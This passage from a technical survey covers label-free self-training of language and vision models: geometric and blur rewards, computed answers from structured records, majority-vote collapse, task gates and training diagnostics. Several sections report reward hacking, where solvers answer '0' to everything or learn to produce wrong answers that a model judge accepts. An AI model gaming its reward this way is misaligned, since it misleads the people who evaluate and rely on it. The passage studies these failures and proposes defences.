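Another way to train without an answer key is to change the image and work out how the prediction should change with it. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues, 2026) describes VISE, in which the model names a prominent object in an unlabelled image and draws a box around it. A program then flips the image, crops it, or slightly rotates, resizes and shifts it, and the model draws the box again. The program uses the exact change it made to the image to calculate where the first box should now be.

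The reward depends on how well the two boxes match. If $B_1$ is the calculated box, $B_2$ is the new prediction and $C$ is the smallest box that encloses both, then

$$\text{GIoU} = \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|} - \frac{|C| - |B_1 \cup B_2|}{|C|}, \qquad r_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\text{GIoU} + 1}{2}$$

The first fraction is the share of the boxes' combined area that overlaps, and the second penalizes empty space between them. Suppose the image is 1,000 units wide and the model's box around a dog runs from 100 to 300 horizontally. After a horizontal flip, the box should run from 700 to 900. If the model answers 750 to 950 at the same height, the boxes share 150 of their combined 250 units, so GIoU is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. If it repeats 100 to 300, the boxes don't overlap, so GIoU is −0.5 and the reward falls to 0.25.

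A model could earn this reward by drawing boxes that move correctly but don't contain the object. VISE therefore asks the model whether it can see the object in the original image, then asks again after blurring the part of the image inside the first box. The second reward is 1 if the model answers yes and then no, and 0 otherwise. A model that says it sees a dog only because the scene looks like a park will tend to answer yes both times and get 0.

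This blur test provided most of the benefit. Venkatraman and colleagues used the CIDEr score to measure how closely Qwen3-VL-2B's captions of COCO images matched those written by people. The base model scored 21.5. Training with the box reward alone raised this to 26.4, the blur test alone to 35.5, and both together to 38.4. With both rewards, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 13.2% to 8.2%. A control run with random rewards stayed near the base model, so further training alone does not explain the gains.

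The model can satisfy both rewards by drawing a box around the whole picture, because the box moves correctly when the image is flipped and blurring everything inside it hides the object. VISE discourages this shortcut by penalising the model for straying far from its original behaviour, but neither reward rules it out. VISE also doesn't supply correct answers to train on. It trains the model to look at the image, which is useful for descriptions, but doesn't teach it to subtract the value of one bar in a chart from another.

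EvoVid applies a similar idea to time. Its questioner receives a bonus when shuffling the frames makes the solver's answers agree less. The questioner writes each question from only eight consecutive frames out of sixteen. The solver is given all sixteen and has to produce both an answer and the stretch of video that the question concerns. It receives a bonus for matching the questioner's stretch, but only when its answer matches the pseudo-label.

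This part of the label comes from the frames the system showed the questioner, so it needs no vote. It is only approximate, because the decisive event may occupy just one of the eight frames. In Huang and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over six video benchmarks was 48.6 without either time-based reward, 49.3 with only the questioner's, 49.2 with only the solver's and 50.0 with both. The average fell to 48.2 when the questioner saw all sixteen frames, which made the solver's extra task trivial.

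The answers still come from a majority vote, which quickly becomes unreliable as the questions get harder. Judged against GPT-5.4's answers, the second-round solver was right on 23.5% of the second-round questions and 18.5% of the third-round ones. A solver this weak can produce mostly correct labels only if its wrong answers rarely agree with each other or the gate removes most of the questions it gets wrong.

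### Computing the answer from a description

In VQS (Verifiable QA Generation for Self-Evolving Models), Heakl and colleagues have the model describe each image in a structured record. An ordinary program then writes a question about the record and computes its answer, so the labels do not come from the solver's answers.

In the VQS example, a photograph shows one mug. The solver counts the mugs five times and three of its answers are 2, so a majority vote would make 2 the label. If the other two answers are 1, GRPO would then give each wrong answer an advantage of about +0.82 and each correct one −1.22. VQS instead finds one mug in the record and computes the answer 1, so each correct answer gets +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. The solver can therefore learn an answer that it gives in only a minority of its attempts.

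The record comes from a parser, a second copy of the same model with its own training. It has to follow one of four schemas, which are fixed forms with named fields:

- For a photo, it lists objects with their attributes and positions, and relations such as "on" or "holding".
- For a chart, it lists each series and its values.
- For a diagram, it lists the labelled parts and the arrows between them.
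- For an infographic, it lists each label with its number and unit.

The software allows the parser to write only text that fits the schema. If a chart value is illegible, the parser can record it as missing, and the templates skip it.

Each template pairs a question with a short program. For the mug, the program selects the objects named "mug" and counts them. Other templates subtract one chart value from another or follow arrows through a diagram. The program produces no question when the record doesn't support a single answer, for instance when two values tie for highest. The parser then rewrites the question in more natural language without changing the answer. In a check of 437 questions, at least 99% of the rewritten questions still matched the program for each model size.

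A question must pass three filters before the solver trains on it. First, in the fact check, the parser's model looks at the image again and answers yes or no to each fact the program used. One "no" removes the question. Second, in the blind gate, the same model answers the question four times without the image, and VQS drops the question if more than half of these guesses are correct. This gate would remove VisPlay's question about the difference between 1 and 0, which needed no X-ray. Third, the solver answers the question eight times, and VQS keeps it only if some answers are right and some are wrong.

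The last filter makes sure that GRPO has something to learn from. It also removes wrong labels that never match the solver's answers, but it discards the questions furthest beyond the solver's ability.

### Training the parser without labels

VQS trains the parser before the solver because a mistake in the parser's record becomes a mistake in the solver's answer. The parser writes four records for each image, and the checker tests every fact in each one. A record's score is the share of its facts that the checker confirms.

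In the mug example, one record passes all eight checks. Another lists the mug as blue and on the wrong side of a book, so it passes six. The four records average 0.75. VQS keeps the best record as a training example because it beats the average by at least 0.10 and contains at least four facts. The four-fact minimum prevents the parser from earning a perfect score with a very short record. This procedure produced 4,792 training examples from 12,000 images, and the parser then learned to imitate them.

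The parser and the checker share weights, so the parser could learn to write things that the checker wrongly accepts. Heakl and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They compared the records with human annotations and found that accuracy rose by 5.0 points on photos, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams. They also changed a number or a label in 247 true-looking claims, and the checker rejected 244 of the altered versions.

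The first result is more reassuring. An altered number is an artificial mistake, and the model may find its own mistakes harder to spot. When four other models reviewed the claims that the checker had accepted, at least two of them rejected 26.7% of the diagram arrows, 8.3% of the chart values, and none of the claims that an object was present. The other models can be wrong too, but a builder who uses VQS on diagrams should have people check the arrows.

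### How often the computed answers are right

People checked the labels from three sources against the images, using the same 500 questions, 125 for each type of image. The vote took the most common of five answers, which had to make up more than 30% of the samples. The judge chose from the same five answers.

| Source | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
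| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% | about 359 | about 21 |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | about 351 | about 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | about 373 | about 81 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. VQS keeps fewer questions, but it ends up with about as many correct labels as the vote and only a fifth as many wrong ones. The differences are much too large to be due to chance. They apply only to the kinds of questions the templates can produce, and a vote or a judge may do better or worse on free-form questions.

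The fact check tests only what is in the record, so it cannot catch the parser's omissions, which these totals don't show. If a photo contains two mugs and the parser lists one, every claim about that mug may be true while the count is wrong.

Heakl and colleagues give an example in which the check succeeded partly by luck. A chart showed values from 2000 to 2030, but the chart schema allows only 24 points per series, so the record stopped at 2023. The program added the three highest values in the record and got 14.4, which was wrong because it left out higher values from later years. The check removed the question only because the parser had also misread the values for 2021 to 2023. Had the parser read them correctly, the check would not have caught the error.

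### Which parts of VQS matter

Heakl and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and trained Qwen3-VL-2B on the result. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Version | Solver's score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 59.2 |
| Untrained parser | 58.0 |
| Parser trained on randomly chosen records | 61.5 |
| No fact check | 60.9 |
| No blind gate | 61.8 |
| Schema not enforced | 61.9 |
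| No difficulty filter | 62.1 |
| Questions and programs written by the model | 61.4 |
| Full VQS | 62.4 |

With an untrained parser, the solver ended up scoring below the base model's 59.22. When rated by hand, 13.2% of this parser's answers were wrong, compared with 3.9% after training. Even 13.2% is lower than the error rate of a majority vote, yet VisPlay's labels did not push the same model below its starting score, so the share of wrong labels can't fully explain the drop. A wrong computed answer may do more harm because it can teach the solver a new mistake, while a wrong majority label mostly repeats one the solver already makes.

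Most of the recovery came from training the parser at all. Imitating records chosen at random from its own output brought the solver to 61.5, and choosing the best-checked records added only 0.9. Of that gain, 0.4 came from checking each fact separately instead of asking for one verdict on the whole record, which is too small a difference to be sure of. The fact check on individual questions is better supported, since removing it lowered the score by 1.5 points. Ordering the training questions within each type from few steps to many scored 1.1 points higher than a random order.

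### What people still have to write

VQS needs no human answers, but people wrote its four schemas and 70 template families. The solver's gain over the base model grew from 1.9 points with 10 families to 3.18 with all 70, and showed no sign of levelling off. The most useful families combine several facts. Scores on questions about differences between chart values rose by 7.4 points, while scores on whether an object is present fell by 0.2, probably because the base model already answered presence questions well.

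Letting the model write the questions and programs would remove most of this work, but it lowered the score by 1.0 point in the test above. This happened because a program can run correctly without answering the question paired with it, and only 85.3% of the questions matched what their programs computed.

The templates also limit what the solver can practise. A photo record holds at most ten objects with three attributes each, so VQS cannot count the people in a crowd. None of the four schemas has a field for why someone in a photo is running, what will probably happen next, or whether a shadow on an X-ray is a fracture. A builder can add a schema for a new kind of image if the image's important facts fit into fields and a model can check each one. For questions that depend on interpretation, labels still come from a vote, a judge or a person.

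## How wrong answers come to be rewarded, and what prevents it

A vote or a judge will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Over thousands of questions, these errors may cancel out, or they may build on one another until the system earns nearly the full reward for answers that are nearly all wrong. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and reward exploitation for earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

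Suppose six of ten sampled answers to a question share the same mistake and the other four are correct. The proportions are the same as for the miscounted mug, so GRPO again gives each wrong answer an advantage of about +0.82 and each correct one −1.22. With the right label, each correct answer would have received +1.22. Training suppresses the truth exactly as hard as it should have encouraged it, and the pressure grows as the mistake spreads:

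| Answers that share the mistake | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of each correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 8 of 10 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 9 of 10 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | None left |

Once all ten answers agree, the question has no further effect on the solver, so it can no longer undo the damage either.

### Why a vote strengthens the answer it starts with

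He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, turn this into a theorem. Let $p$ be the probability that the solver gives its most common answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from its current behaviour. If training continued until it had made the most of the current vote, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

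This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%.

In practice, training takes only one step towards this optimum before the next vote. The theorem covers this case if the most common answer stays the same throughout and every update makes it more likely. The probability of that answer then approaches 1, and the probabilities of all other answers approach 0. For this to follow, the increases must add up to enough, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The derivation also penalizes distance from the solver's latest version, so nothing pulls the solver back towards the base model.

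He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of a vote. On 22 of them, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely. The most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

If voting had only this effect, it would be fairly harmless. The solver would end up always giving the answer it used to give most often, so its accuracy would settle at the original vote's accuracy, which is usually higher than a single attempt's. Actual training runs have gone both better and much worse than this.

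### Why many wrong labels do little harm

The example of the ten answers treats one question in isolation, but each training step updates the shared weights using many questions at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured the effect of this in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. With 64 to 128 questions per step, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the solver's answers to it.

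A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own question. In the first training step of their main model, the vote was wrong on 76 of 256 questions. The combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

This works because the errors point in different directions. If 76 errors have nothing in common, they add up to only about nine times the size of one, since the sum grows with the square root of the number. The part of the learning signal that questions share may be small for each question, but it adds up in full. Wilson and colleagues prove a simple version of this for random mistakes. If each reward is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, the expected update is

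$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) \times \text{the update from correct rewards}$$

When 30% of the rewards are flipped at random, the update is 40% as large but points the same way. In experiments, random flips of up to 30% left the update's direction intact. Flipping the same share systematically, by reversing the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, destroyed that direction.

Cancellation can't be the only reason wrong labels do so little harm. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, choosing problems where a wrong answer usually got the highest reward, and it still began to solve two other problems. Wilson and colleagues' result describes single updates, and over a full run, training on the true answers still did better. The questions were also varied maths problems written by people. A questioner that has learned to ask for the same kind of blind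 guess about every picture will probably lead to more similar errors.

### One answer for every question

The worst shared error is giving the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a solver which always answers "0" wins every vote.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained by majority vote. Asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model correctly simplifies the fraction to 109/33, adds the two numbers to get 142, and then answers 0. The vote compares only final answers, so the model could reason correctly, ignore the result and still earn the reward. In this kind of training, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

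This kind of collapse breaks the theorem's first assumption, because the solver replaces its original answers with a single answer that is rewarded on every question, rather than becoming more confident in the original ones.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed such a collapse from the start. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO dataset. Accuracy on other competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did when training on the true answers, and roughly doubled. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, then fell sharply. As it fell, the reward jumped and the model's behaviour moved abruptly away from the base model's. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

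Better settings seem to delay the collapse without preventing it. He, Zuo and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of answers per question. With the most stable combination, a 1.7-billion-parameter model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself.

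How much a solver gains before this happens depends on what it already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

Very small sets of questions are an exception. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of one competition, it settled on one answer to each problem and its accuracy held steady. They suggest that its answers stopped disagreeing, leaving it nothing to learn from, before it found a single answer it could give to every question. Self-evolving systems are built to produce many new questions, so the model continues to be rewarded for searching for such an answer.

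### Persuading a judge

A judge that sees each answer separately can't reward answers for agreeing with each other, but a solver can still learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Training then raised the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

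The setting was deliberately restrictive. The model had to reply in a fixed format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy far below what it could normally achieve. When it was allowed to reason, its accuracy on a related set of problems began at 84%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 0.09. The gap follows from simple accounting:

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

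Here $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap can't exceed $1 - a$, the share of answers that are wrong. A solver that is usually right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept, so the risk of rewarding wrong answers is greatest on tasks near the limit of the solver's ability, which are also the tasks questioners are meant to write.

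Training mainly raised $f$, from 0.65 to 0.91. Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A panel of three models from different families, all of which had to approve an answer, accepted 44% of the wrong ones before training and 55% after. Using the panel as the reward didn't help, because the solver learned to produce wrong answers that all three models approved. A larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of the solver's mistakes.

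The effect does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation.

### Survive or Collapse

Most proposed remedies change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of which tasks enter the training data matters more. They tested this on a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both writes small programs and predicts their output.

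Their gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response that the software can parse goes into the training data. The gate establishes only that an answer exists, without giving it to the solver.

Pu and colleagues varied the solver's and the questioner's rewards separately. The solver's reward depended either on matching the program's true output or on the share of its own answers that agreed with each other. The questioner's reward was higher when the solver failed, and they measured failure against either the true output or the questioner's own answer.

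They ran seven combinations on two tasks. One task used ordinary Python programs. The other used a tiny language the model could not have seen before, with 15 operations on whole numbers. Each expression in that language has at most one possible value.

| Questioner judged by | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python (0.14 before training) | Tiny language (0.53 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
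| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, a solver that never saw a true output did nearly as well on Python as one that always saw the true output. Every solver ended close to zero without the gate.

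Within about 200 steps, the solvers rewarded for agreement were earning nearly the full reward, but almost none of their answers were correct. Ambiguous programs contributed to this failure. Once the solver had settled on a stock answer, agreement was easiest on these tasks, so they earned high rewards and influenced training despite being bad tasks.

The solvers rewarded for giving the true output failed because the questioner often wrote programs that had no stable output. The result depended on a random internal ordering, on how the computer displayed decimals, or on side effects. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it explains less well why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost nothing.

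### When a better-informed questioner makes things worse

Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when the questioner's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a questioner with access to the truth writes cleaner, better-structured programs. The solver's answers converge more easily on such programs, and the solver is rewarded whether or not the answer they converge on is correct. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards gave an accuracy of 0.67.

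The evidence for this effect is weak, because it compares only the speed of two runs that both ended near zero, and Pu and colleagues do not report repeating them. On the tiny language, the run with the better-informed questioner finished at 0.38 and the other at 0.18. The safer conclusion is that checking one role against reality does not protect the other.

### How much leakage a gate can tolerate

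Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that let through some programs that failed the check. They varied the chance of a failing program getting through (the leak rate) in the version where neither role's reward used the true output.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. The problem was therefore visible in the training measures at a much lower leak rate than in the test scores.

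The failure took even longer to show up in a broader average over several kinds of coding problem. At a leak rate of 40%, this average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so a builder who checked only that the model still beat its base version would have missed the failure. With the strict gate, the same average had reached 0.619.

As with RISE's supervisor, the share of bad tasks in the training data depends on these rates and on how many bad tasks the questioner writes. If 800 of 1,000 programs are bad, a leak rate of 20% admits 160 of them alongside the 200 good ones, so 44% of the new data is bad.

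The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Test accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. Yet the run that leaked 5% from the start ended at 0.668. Either a late leak does more harm than an early one, which would be odd, or results vary considerably between runs.

### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

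The Python results in the table strongly support the claim. With the gate on, changing the rewards moved accuracy by 4 points, while removing the gate lowered it by more than 60. On the tiny language, however, the reward decided whether the system collapsed when there was no gate. Solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. Pu and colleagues reply that a language without ambiguous outputs itself acts as a gate. That is reasonable, but then the important condition is that each task has a definite answer, however the builder ensures it.

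The results on the tiny language are also only weak evidence that the gate improves learning. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to distinguish one ungated run's 0.58 from the gated runs' 0.60 to 0.63.

A gate is not always enough. The competition problems that Shafayat and colleagues used were written by people and came with reference answers, so presumably nearly all would pass any test for having a definite answer. Training by majority vote on these problems still collapsed within 700 steps, the length of Pu and colleagues' longest run. The gate may have been enough in *Survive or Collapse* because predicting the output of a short program is a narrower task, or because the solver received partial credit for minority answers. Nobody has tested these explanations.

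Systems that learn from photographs face a further problem, because no program can run a photograph twice and check that it gives the same answer. VisPlay's gate, which keeps questions with moderate agreement, does not test whether an answer exists. RISE's supervisor comes closer by checking whether the image contains enough information. It prevented a collapse in the smaller model, which fits Pu and colleagues' argument. But the supervisor is a model with imperfect judgement, so it lets some bad questions through. The fact check in VQS is stricter because it tests each claim behind a computed answer, though it also relies on a model's interpretation of the image.

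The gate and the reward seem to protect against different failures. A gate removes questions that have no right answer, but it can't help when the solver repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a good question. Fixing that requires a better source of labels.

### Labels from somewhere other than the latest solver

In ordinary majority voting, the solver that receives the reward also casts the votes that determine it. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of separating these roles.

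In the first approach, another model rewords each problem without changing its meaning. The solver answers both versions several times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. An answer that depends on how the problem happens to be worded therefore receives less reward.

The second uses a slow-moving teacher, a copy of the solver whose weights follow the solver's at a delay. The teacher casts the votes, and after each step its weights change slightly:

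$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{solver}}$$

The value of $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The teacher takes about 69 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the solver when $\alpha$ is 0.99, and almost 7,000 when it is 0.9999. A solver that suddenly starts answering "0" therefore loses its reward, because the teacher still votes for the old answers.

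Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 of the DAPO problems and tested it on three sets of maths problems:

| Source of the label | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Slow-moving teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| Teacher's vote on the rephrased question | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
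| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

The teacher provided most of the benefit. Much of the large gain on GSM8K probably came from the model learning how to present an answer, since the untrained model scored far lower on GSM8K than on MATH500, even though GSM8K's problems are easier.

Rephrasing alone was stable on an easier training set but collapsed on DAPO. This is unsurprising, because a solver that answers "0" to every question also answers "0" to every rephrased one. Runs with the teacher stayed stable, but they lasted only about 300 steps, and He, Zuo and colleagues saw collapses that took 1,000 steps. The teacher also eventually follows the solver, so it offers little protection against slow drift.

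More simply, Shafayat and colleagues had the base model produce all the labels once, before training. This stabilised training and matched the results of ordinary voting. Fixing the labels keeps them from deteriorating but also from improving. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, freezing the teacher lowered the GSM8K score from 94.0 to 88.4.

Shafayat and colleagues also got good results by training on only the easiest third of the problems, including when they judged easiness by how strongly the solver's answers agreed. Performance then improved over three passes through the data and came close to that of training with true answers on the full set. VisPlay does the opposite by rewarding its questioner for questions that split the solver's answers evenly. A builder who expects a collapse could make the gate require more agreement, but each question would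 then provide a weaker learning signal.

Other remedies change what counts as a good answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues reward a response when its intermediate steps already point towards its final answer, which should penalise a model that derives 142 and reports 0. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines a more careful vote with a smaller update on questions where the solver gives very few different answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average over three maths tests from 51.6 to 53.3, still well below the 78.7 reached by training on the true answers to the same test problems.

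### Making the judge answer first

A judge becomes more reliable if it has to solve the problem before assessing a solver's answer. In Zhou's tests on 128 problems, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the result and reject anything doubtful. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the solver's answer in both cases, but in the first, seeing it had apparently led the judge to justify it.

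Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer, then accepted that answer only if it exactly matched its own. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the exploitation, but the solver's accuracy hardly changed.

This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, while the same model scored about 20% as a solver under the restrictive format. In most self-evolving systems, the judge has no such advantage because it works under conditions similar to the solver's. In a coding test, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate shrank from 0.38 to 0.23 when an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from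 0.59 to 0.64.

RISE's supervisor sees the majority answer before checking it. Having the supervisor answer the question itself first would be a small change, and would help when it can read the image correctly but tends to accept an answer it is shown, though not when it misreads the image the same way the solver does.

### What to log during training

Rising agreement alone doesn't show whether a solver is learning or collapsing, because a solver that is learning also becomes more consistent. Yang, Xia and colleagues tracked the average agreement share and accuracy during training. When the majority answer was rewarded, agreement rose much faster than when the true answer was rewarded, and accuracy levelled off once agreement reached its limit. It is therefore most useful to compare two measures that should move together, such as agreement and accuracy.

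| What to log | Sign of trouble | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement share and accuracy on labelled questions | Agreement climbs while accuracy stalls | Yang, Xia and colleagues |
| Training reward and distance from the base model | Both jump suddenly | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Reward and true accuracy on training tasks with known answers | The gap widens, even if test scores hold | Pu and colleagues |
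| How soon the reward levels off | It nears its maximum early, with little gain on other tests | Rahman and colleagues |
| Length of responses | They become very short, or repeat until they reach the limit | Zhang, Zhu and colleagues |
| Share of known wrong answers that the judge accepts | It rises from round to round | Zhou |

The frequency of the most common final answer across all questions is also a useful check. If "0" rises from 3% of the answers to 30%, the problem is visible without a benchmark.

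Several of these checks need some questions with known answers, but not many. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used them to decide when to stop training. The stopping point was close to the peak on every other test. For a system that learns from images, charts drawn from known data are an easy source of such questions. They won't reveal a collapse that affects only photographs, so the builder also needs people to answer some questions about photographs.

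## Deciding how many rounds to run

A self-evolving system can stop improving long before it collapses. Further rounds then waste compute and may undo earlier gains. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran six methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base and tested the solver after every round on held-out competition problems from the MATH dataset.

| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy at round 15 |
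|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% |

STaR and SPIN are older self-training methods, and R-Diverse is a self-play method designed to keep the questions varied. All six methods improved, levelled off and then declined. The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The untrained model scores 68% on MATH in the same paper's main comparison, so the scoring here was probably stricter, and part of the decline may come from changes in how the solver writes its answers.

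Performance can also peak sooner. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two maths models on pseudo-labels the models had generated. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Later rounds added little or lowered the score. The number of rounds used in one paper is therefore a poor guide for another system.

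### Why the gains run out

Once a solver gives its most common answer nearly every time, majority votes have nothing left to teach it. Wang and colleagues state a general version of this limit:

$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \le I(P_t; X)$$

$P_t$ is the model at round $t$, $X$ is the ability it should acquire, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the model is the only source of tasks and labels, training can preserve or lose information about $X$ but cannot add any. Accuracy can still rise for a while, because a single answer often doesn't reveal all the information in the model. The inequality does not predict when these gains will end. It also does not apply when a Python interpreter, a new set of images or a person supplies outside information.

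Worsening labels, as in VisPlay, are another cause. Yu and colleagues attribute the plateau in their runs to accumulated label errors, though they do not test this. Correct labels would not remove the problem entirely, since the basic loop in the table checked answers against the true ones and still declined more than any other method.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports an even sharper fall. Qwen2.5-7B wrote programs for competition problems and was rewarded when the programs passed real tests. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200, although neither the tasks nor the reward had changed. Lin thinks the model came to rely too heavily on a few patterns that had earned rewards. A stronger penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse. Lin used REINFORCE, an older and less stable relative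 of GRPO, so other systems may not fall as fast.

A loop can also run out of useful new tasks. When Pu and colleagues trained with their strict gate, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while the questioner kept supplying new programs. It then improved slowly on stored programs until about step 440, when it stalled. By the end, fewer than 1% of the questioner's outputs entered the training data. Loosening the gate did not help, because the questioner was producing too few new programs at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding tasks from outside the loop.

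Yu and colleagues measured how much outside examples can widen the range of tasks. They had models write 1,000 queries each and calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of query a set contains. Without examples, the most varied set scored 12.0. Prompting with examples drawn from a whole dataset raised the score to 29.1, higher than the human-written examples, which scored 20.0.

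### Losing what is rare

A model's unusual output may be disappearing even when its typical output looks sound. In the extreme form, which researchers call model collapse, models trained on the output of earlier models progressively lose quality and variety. In the simplest case, a model only has to learn how often each word occurs. It estimates the frequencies from a sample, generates a new sample from those estimates, and learns from that, so a word missing from one sample can never return.

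Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate what happens if a share $\alpha$ of each new sample comes from the true source. With a fixed sample size $n$, the expected squared error settles at

$$R_\infty = \frac{R_0}{1 - \frac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2}$$

where $R_0$ is the error after the first round, which uses only real data. If half of each large sample is real, the error settles at about 1.3 times $R_0$, and if a tenth is real, at about 5.3 times. With no real data it grows to $n$ times $R_0$, by which point the model produces only one word. But if the samples keep growing and the real share stays above some fixed minimum, the error shrinks towards zero. The real data must be new each time. This is a much simpler learner than a language model, so the useful result is the pattern, not the exact multiples.

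*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied the same process in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model produced 50,000 passages to train the next one. Every new model started from the same base weights, so any damage could carry over from one generation to the next only through the text.

Compositional structure is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammar, as in "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student." In LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a test that ended after three generations would have missed the decline. The early rise was not just a clean-up of messy text, because a smaller rise also appeared when the first passages were perfectly regular.

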